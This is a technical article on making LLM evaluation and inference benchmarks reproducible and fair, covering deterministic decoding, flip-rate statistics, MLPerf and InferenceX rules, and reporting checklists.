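Seeded sampling selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. A given seed always produces the same answer, so a tester can draw 64 varied answers with 64 seeds and later reproduce all of them.

Rounding noise would be a poor substitute for these samples, because researchers could use it to find near ties but not to measure how often the model would give each answer. In Yuan and colleagues' near tie between "know" and "have", sampling would choose a third word, "need", about 3% of the time. Greedy decoding with rounding noise would practically never choose "need", because its logit was 22 BF16 steps below the highest.

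The stronger practical objection is that deterministic inference is slower. If a deterministic mode takes 1.5 times as long, the same GPU time produces only two-thirds as many samples, and the standard error of the average score grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. Testers who want to estimate an average score may therefore do better to spend the GPU time on more samples in the ordinary mode. Determinism is more useful when a tester needs to trace one changed answer to its cause.

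### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Batch-invariant kernels use one fixed order of addition out of many, and that order is not inherently more accurate than the others. When two tokens nearly tie, the same one is selected on every run, so a wrong answer may be repeated every time. The choice can be arbitrary. In the one ReproFuse problem that produced different texts, two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, and the software selected the one with the lower number in the vocabulary.

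Qin and colleagues likewise define determinism so that a system can satisfy it while computing the wrong logits. Their tests would not detect a bug that affects every run equally. If a model sometimes gets a benchmark question right, a deterministic mode makes it always get that question right or always get it wrong. The score then stays the same across runs, but it still depends partly on luck in which of those questions the model gets right.

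## Rules and routines for a fair comparison

A deterministic mode can make a score repeatable, but repeatability doesn't establish that one model is better than another. If the mode is slower, its timings also differ from what most users would see. Most researchers therefore run ordinary software, keep the machine as constant as they can, and measure the remaining variation.

### Keeping the machine constant

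Two GPUs of the same type can differ in speed by several percent, so the simplest rule is to run every method on the same physical machine. In their comparison of vLLM and SGLang, Anwar and Keshvadi kept one cloud GPU between runs instead of releasing it. Even so, the provider reclaimed the machine twice during the second round and supplied a replacement. If the claim is about a type of GPU and not about a program, the tester needs several GPUs of each type.

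Anwar and Keshvadi sent requests from a program on a separate machine in the same cluster. The program would have competed with the engine for processor time if it had run on the GPU's machine. Running it outside the cluster would have added the delay of the public internet to every timing.

Researchers should also rerun the baseline instead of copying its time from an earlier paper, because the copied time comes from another machine and often from older software. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), software improvements made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in version 6.0 of the benchmark, which came out the same year. A new method timed against the older result could look up to 1.6 times as fast as the baseline without being any better. Scaling an old time by PassMark scores corrects for the processor but not for the software.

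A GPU's clock can drift during a session. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool can lock it at a fixed frequency. A locked clock still drops when the chip reaches its power or temperature limit, so the frequency should be low enough for the chip to sustain during the heaviest kernels. Locking the clock works well for comparing two programs on one GPU, but it is less suitable for comparing two types of GPU, because buyers pay partly for the ability to run faster when power allows. A tester who leaves the clock unlocked should alternate between the methods being compared.

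Before timing anything, the tester does some warm-up runs and discards the results. If prefix caching is on, the warm-up prompts should differ from the test prompts. Otherwise the cache will already hold the test prompts, and the engine will skip most of the work of reading them. The program must also wait for the GPU to finish its queued work before it starts and stops the timer.

Researchers usually install an engine as a container image, which packages the program with its libraries. An image has a tag, such as v0.6.3, but the publisher can later move the tag to a different build. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it always refers to the same build. Anwar and Keshvadi list the digests of the images they used. The GPU driver sits outside the container, so researchers need to record its version separately.

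Even a pinned image can behave differently on another machine, because engines choose some settings based on the hardware they detect. Anwar and Keshvadi therefore took each engine's settings from its start-up log rather than the options they had passed to it. Rane also read the engine's counters before and after each task. The counters showed that prefix caching had reused about 1.42 million tokens and that 1,982 prompts were long enough for chunked prefill to split. Without such a check, a feature that never ran would appear to have no effect.

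### When to run everything on a CPU

Running a neural method and a conventional solver on the same CPU removes the difference in hardware. This is fair if the claim is that the neural method needs less computation, or if its users won't have a GPU. If the claim is about how fast a user with a GPU can get an answer, it handicaps the neural method. A neural network's computation is mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do in parallel, and many solvers don't have that advantage.

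Suppose a network takes 1 second per problem on a GPU and 30 seconds on one CPU thread, while a solver takes 10 seconds on that thread. A paper could correctly report that the solver is three times as fast when both run on the CPU thread, or that the network is ten times as fast when it runs on the GPU.

The best course is to report both comparisons and to give the price or power draw of each machine in the second. In a CPU-only test, the researcher also has to limit the number of threads, because neural-network libraries often use every core by default. MLPerf results are of little use for CPU-only comparisons, because Intel's Xeon was the only CPU entered on its own in the September 2026 round, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

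### The standard error of an unchanged system

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the unchanged system at least three times, shuffles the requests in some of the runs, and compares the runs question by question. If the comparison involves a new GPU or a fresh installation, the repeats should vary the GPU or installation too. Ronan warns that a noise floor measured with one device, one request order and one compile cache state understates the noise that readers will see.

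The flip rate from these runs gives the standard error of the difference between two scores. Give each question a value of +1 if its grade went from wrong to right between the runs, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 if it stayed the same. The average of these values is the change in the score. If gains and losses are equally likely, each value has a mean of zero and a variance of f, the flip rate. For n independent questions, the standard error of the average is

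√(f / n)

With a flip rate of 4 percent and 500 questions, that is √(0.04 / 500), or 0.9 percentage points. The table lists values for other cases in percentage points.

| Questions | Flip rate 1% | Flip rate 4% | Flip rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 250 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the measured flip rate of 8.3 percent, the formula gives 0.37 points for 6,016 questions and 1.8 for 250, close to Ronan's estimates of about 0.4 and 1.9.

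The formula underestimates the uncertainty if answers to related questions tend to change together. Rane allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the result on 2,000 random resamples of the data. For MMLU, which covers many subjects, each resample draws whole subjects instead of single questions, so the intervals widen if answers within a subject tend to change together.

Averaging each system over k runs reduces the standard error to √(f / (k × n)), so four runs halve it. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 nearly removes the noise from greedy decoding. A greedy score can still differ from the model's average over random samples, however. On a single machine, a batch-invariant mode can reduce the flip rate to zero. Rane found that this mode slowed generation by only about 4 percent, much less than in most other tests, but other jobs were using the same GPU.

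### Is a two-point lead real?

Suppose model A gets 410 of 500 questions right (82 percent) and model B gets 400 (80 percent), in one run each.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 365 | 45 |
| A wrong | 35 | 55 |

If each model has a flip rate of 4 percent between repeated runs, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.89 points. Model A's lead of 2 points is 2.2 times that, and noise alone would produce a gap this large only about 2.5 percent of the time. So model A probably does better on these 500 questions.

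A claim that A is the better model has to hold for other questions of the same kind too. The two models disagree on 80 questions, or 16 percent. Treating the questions as a random sample, the standard error of the lead is

√((0.16 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 1.79 points

This total already includes the noise between runs, because noise causes some of the 80 disagreements. The choice of questions accounts for the rest, about 1.55 points, and the two parts combine as

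√(0.89² + 1.55²) ≈ 1.79

The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points, so the result doesn't show that A is better. McNemar's test, which uses only the 80 disagreements, leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 35 would occur about 31 percent of the time.

Pairing the answers already helps a lot here, because a tester who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as independent, and the standard error would be about 2.5 points. More repeats would help much less, since even if they removed all the noise between runs, the lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. The test would need about 1,600 questions with single runs, or about 1,200 with that noise removed, for the same lead to reach two standard errors.

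When the same model runs under two settings, most of the disagreements come from noise between runs, so repeats or a deterministic mode help more. Even then, the result may be unclear. Rane's automatic test passes a new setting if it can rule out more than half a point of extra flips, fails it if it can establish more than that, and is otherwise inconclusive. With 3,380 questions and ordinary kernels, both FP8 formats failed, but the results for five of the seven "exact" features were inconclusive.

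Standard confidence intervals like these ignore the effects of the tester's choice of prompt wording, temperature and judge model, and the problem gets worse with more data, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In the example, 5,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.57 points. But if the prompt wording happens to favour model A by one point, that advantage stays the same however many questions there are, so the narrower interval is more likely to miss the true difference.

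### How MLPerf fixes the task

MLPerf compares platforms, so its rules keep the work constant and let the systems vary. The latest round of MLPerf Inference is version 6.1, from September 2026. For version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) describes a benchmark in which a system must reach three accuracy targets while running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Test | Answers per question | Required score |
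|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

AIME is the smallest test, with 30 problems, so it gets the most runs. Over eight runs, the target is 199 correct answers out of 240. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, as they did for a smaller model in an earlier experiment, the average of eight has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A system with true accuracy close to the target could still pass or fail by chance.

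For other large models, MLPerf sets the target relative to a reference run. That run used to be in FP32, but for Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons requires 99 percent of the FP16 reference score.

GPT-OSS-120B was the first MLPerf Inference benchmark to time a system on different data from those used to check its accuracy. The timed task is to summarise medical articles with little reasoning, with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,250 of output on average. A submitter could therefore cheat by switching to faster, less accurate settings for the timed run. To prevent this, one compliance test checks accuracy on GPQA-Diamond with the system in its timed mode. Another requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10 percent of the reference, because shorter summaries take less work to generate.

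The load patterns are also fixed. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines four.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the last is finished | Latency that 90% of requests stay within |
| Multiple stream | Eight at a time, each group after the last is finished | Latency that 99% of requests stay within |
| Server | At random times | Highest arrival rate that meets the latency limit |
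| Offline | All at once | Throughput |

When a server is overloaded, its queue keeps growing, so the measured waiting times depend on how long the test lasts. MLPerf's server scenario avoids this problem by scoring the highest load a system can take while 99 percent of requests stay within the latency limit, rather than the waiting time itself. An overloaded system fails once its queue has grown long enough.

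For GPT-OSS-120B, the server scenario allows 3 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one. Version 6.0 also has an interactive scenario, which allows 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds. This requires generating about 67 tokens per second for each user instead of 12.5.

Submissions fall into two divisions, Closed and Open. Closed entries must use the same model as the reference, although submitters may rewrite the software that runs it. Open entries may use a different model or retrain the reference model, so an Open entry may beat a Closed one because of its model rather than its chip. The Decoder notes that AMD entered its video-generation result for version 6.0 in the Open division, which limits comparison with NVIDIA's.

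Some optimisations need specific rules. In the interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, submitters may use speculative decoding only with DeepSeek's official component for guessing tokens, which they may not retrain or compress. Otherwise a submitter could train the component on the benchmark's questions, and it would guess better in the test than in normal use.

MLPerf's organisers enforce all this through their submission rules. Under the 2024 version, the chair releases the random seeds that generate the load about a week before the deadline, which leaves little time to tune a system to one particular sequence of requests. Submitters must provide their code, logs and a description of the system, including the processors, memory, networking and software versions, but the GPU's clock frequency is optional. Competing companies, which have a commercial reason to look closely, then review each other's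 entries and can file objections. The committee may waive a correction that would change performance by less than 2 percent.

A reader still has to check the number of chips. In NVIDIA's table of server results for DeepSeek-R1, a system with 288 older-generation GPUs produces 2.03 million tokens per second, and one with 72 of the new Vera Rubin GPUs produces 1.18 million. The larger system is 1.7 times as fast, but per GPU the newer one is 2.3 times as fast. MLCommons requires anyone who compares results to state differences in chip count, version, division and scenario.

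### Identical settings or the best settings

Identical settings are best for finding the cause of a performance difference. Anwar and Keshvadi could attribute most of SGLang's advantage to chunked prefill only because they changed that setting and kept the others constant. But settings with similar names may do different things. vLLM and SGLang both have an option for the share of GPU memory to use, set to 0.88 in vLLM and 0.85 in SGLang. vLLM's option limits the memory of the whole engine, while SGLang's sets aside memory for the weights and other fixed data, so using the same number for both wouldn't guarantee caches of the same size.

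Small differences in memory can change how many prompts fit in the cache. On the 24 GB GPU in that study, at most 15 prompts of 4,096 tokens fit if they share no text. Each takes about half a gigabyte, so 3 percent of the GPU's memory is enough for one more.

A shared setting can also favour one platform. If both GPUs have to use a batch size of 16, the one with more memory and more multiprocessors may be half idle. A buyer wouldn't run it that way, so the result would be little help in choosing between them.

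InferenceX, a continuously updated benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lets settings differ between platforms. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes its third version, which runs on more than 1,000 chips, including several generations from NVIDIA and AMD. The benchmark mostly uses standard releases of the vLLM and SGLang engines, with settings from the recipes their developers publish. This is meant to measure the performance customers actually get and to keep out builds that a vendor has tuned for the benchmark. SemiAnalysis publishes the logs and checks accuracy at every measured point.

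The new version also changes the workload. Earlier versions used fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. AgentX replays the work of coding agents, with many turns, contexts of up to a million tokens and more than 95 percent of the prompt text already in the cache. How an engine handles cached text therefore affects the result far more than before, and a platform that did well on the fixed lengths may not do well on AgentX.

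MLPerf and InferenceX both allow tuning, but by different people. In MLPerf, each submitter prepares its own entry, so the result shows what the vendor's experts can achieve. InferenceX tests a setup closer to what an ordinary customer can install, but its results also depend on how much work has gone into each platform's public recipe. A slow result may mean a slow chip or a neglected recipe. Developers use the benchmark to guide some of that work. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that developers made using AgentX as a guide. These changes make results from different months hard to compare, even for the same chip.

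MLPerf has since moved closer to this approach. MLCommons (2026) introduced MLPerf Endpoints, which sends requests over a network to any service with a suitable address and lets submitters publish audited results at any time. Submitters tune the system separately for each level of load, and a chart shows the tradeoff between total throughput and per-user speed. The measured points on the chart are not connected, because a system may run out of memory or slow down sharply between them.

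A tuned curve makes it easy to pick a flattering point. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reports that in agent tasks, NVIDIA's new platform delivers more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. Such a ratio can vary greatly with the speed each user requires. If the old system can barely reach that speed, its throughput there is close to zero, and the ratio becomes very large.

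Tuning often includes switching to a shorter number format, which an accuracy target doesn't rule out. Rane's FP8 cache passed a one-point accuracy test even though it flipped twice as many grades as a change in request order did. That may be acceptable to a buyer who cares about average quality, but not to a researcher who wants the two platforms to give the same answers.

The most informative studies, such as Anwar and Keshvadi's, report results with each platform's default or best settings and again with matched settings. The first comparison shows how large the gap is in practice, and the second shows how much of it comes from configuration. If only one comparison is possible, matched settings are better for supporting a claim about why one system is faster, and the best settings are better for a claim about which one to buy. Researchers who use the best settings should also report how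 much they tuned each platform, because a new method usually gets more tuning than its baseline.

### Reporting standards

Researchers who use language models to produce data face a similar problem, since a reader who repeats the work will get slightly different labels. In July 2026, Coqueret and colleagues, including the economist Lars Vilhuber, proposed a reporting standard for articles and their accompanying data and code packages, with guidance for journals' data editors. They consider exact reproduction generally impossible with a company's API. With an open model on the researcher's own computer, exact reproduction depends on the complete hardware and software stack, so reporting only the model's name and a temperature of zero is not enough.

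*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives a more detailed list for generative models. Researchers should report the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software and, for an API, the date of access. They should release the data and, where possible, the code. They should also run the task several times and report the variation, with more runs when the results are less certain. The list doesn't mention the type of GPU, the number format or the batch size, all of which can change an answer when researchers run the model themselves. MLPerf's system description covers the hardware much better.

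The same guideline counts a replication as successful if the results fall within margins chosen in advance, for example within two standard deviations of the original average, even if the new labels don't match the old ones. Similar margins apply to the spread of the results, disagreement on individual items and the coefficients of any regression that uses the labels.

Margins based on the original study's own variation make a noisy study easier to replicate. If the original runs averaged 80 percent and the margin is two standard deviations, a replication must land between 78 and 82 when the standard deviation is 1 point, but can land anywhere from 72 to 88 when it is 4 points. A fixed limit, such as the largest difference that would leave the study's conclusion unchanged, avoids this problem.

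### A checklist

For a claim about outputs, such as a score or a set of labels:

- Send exactly the same tokens to every system, and record the model version, number format and sampling settings.
- Run an unchanged system at least three times, shuffle the requests, and report the flip rate.
- Compare the systems question by question, and include the choice of questions in the uncertainty.
- If noise between runs dominates, use FP32 or more repeats. If the choice of questions dominates, add questions.

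For a claim about timing:

- Use one machine for all methods, or several of each type if the claim is about the hardware.
- Rerun a strong baseline at equal accuracy.
- Lock the clock or alternate between methods, warm up first, and wait for the GPU before starting and stopping the timer.
- Record the chip count, driver, container digest and resolved configuration.
- State the load, batch size and output length, and give latency and throughput together.
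- Say whether the settings were identical or tuned for each platform, and who tuned them.
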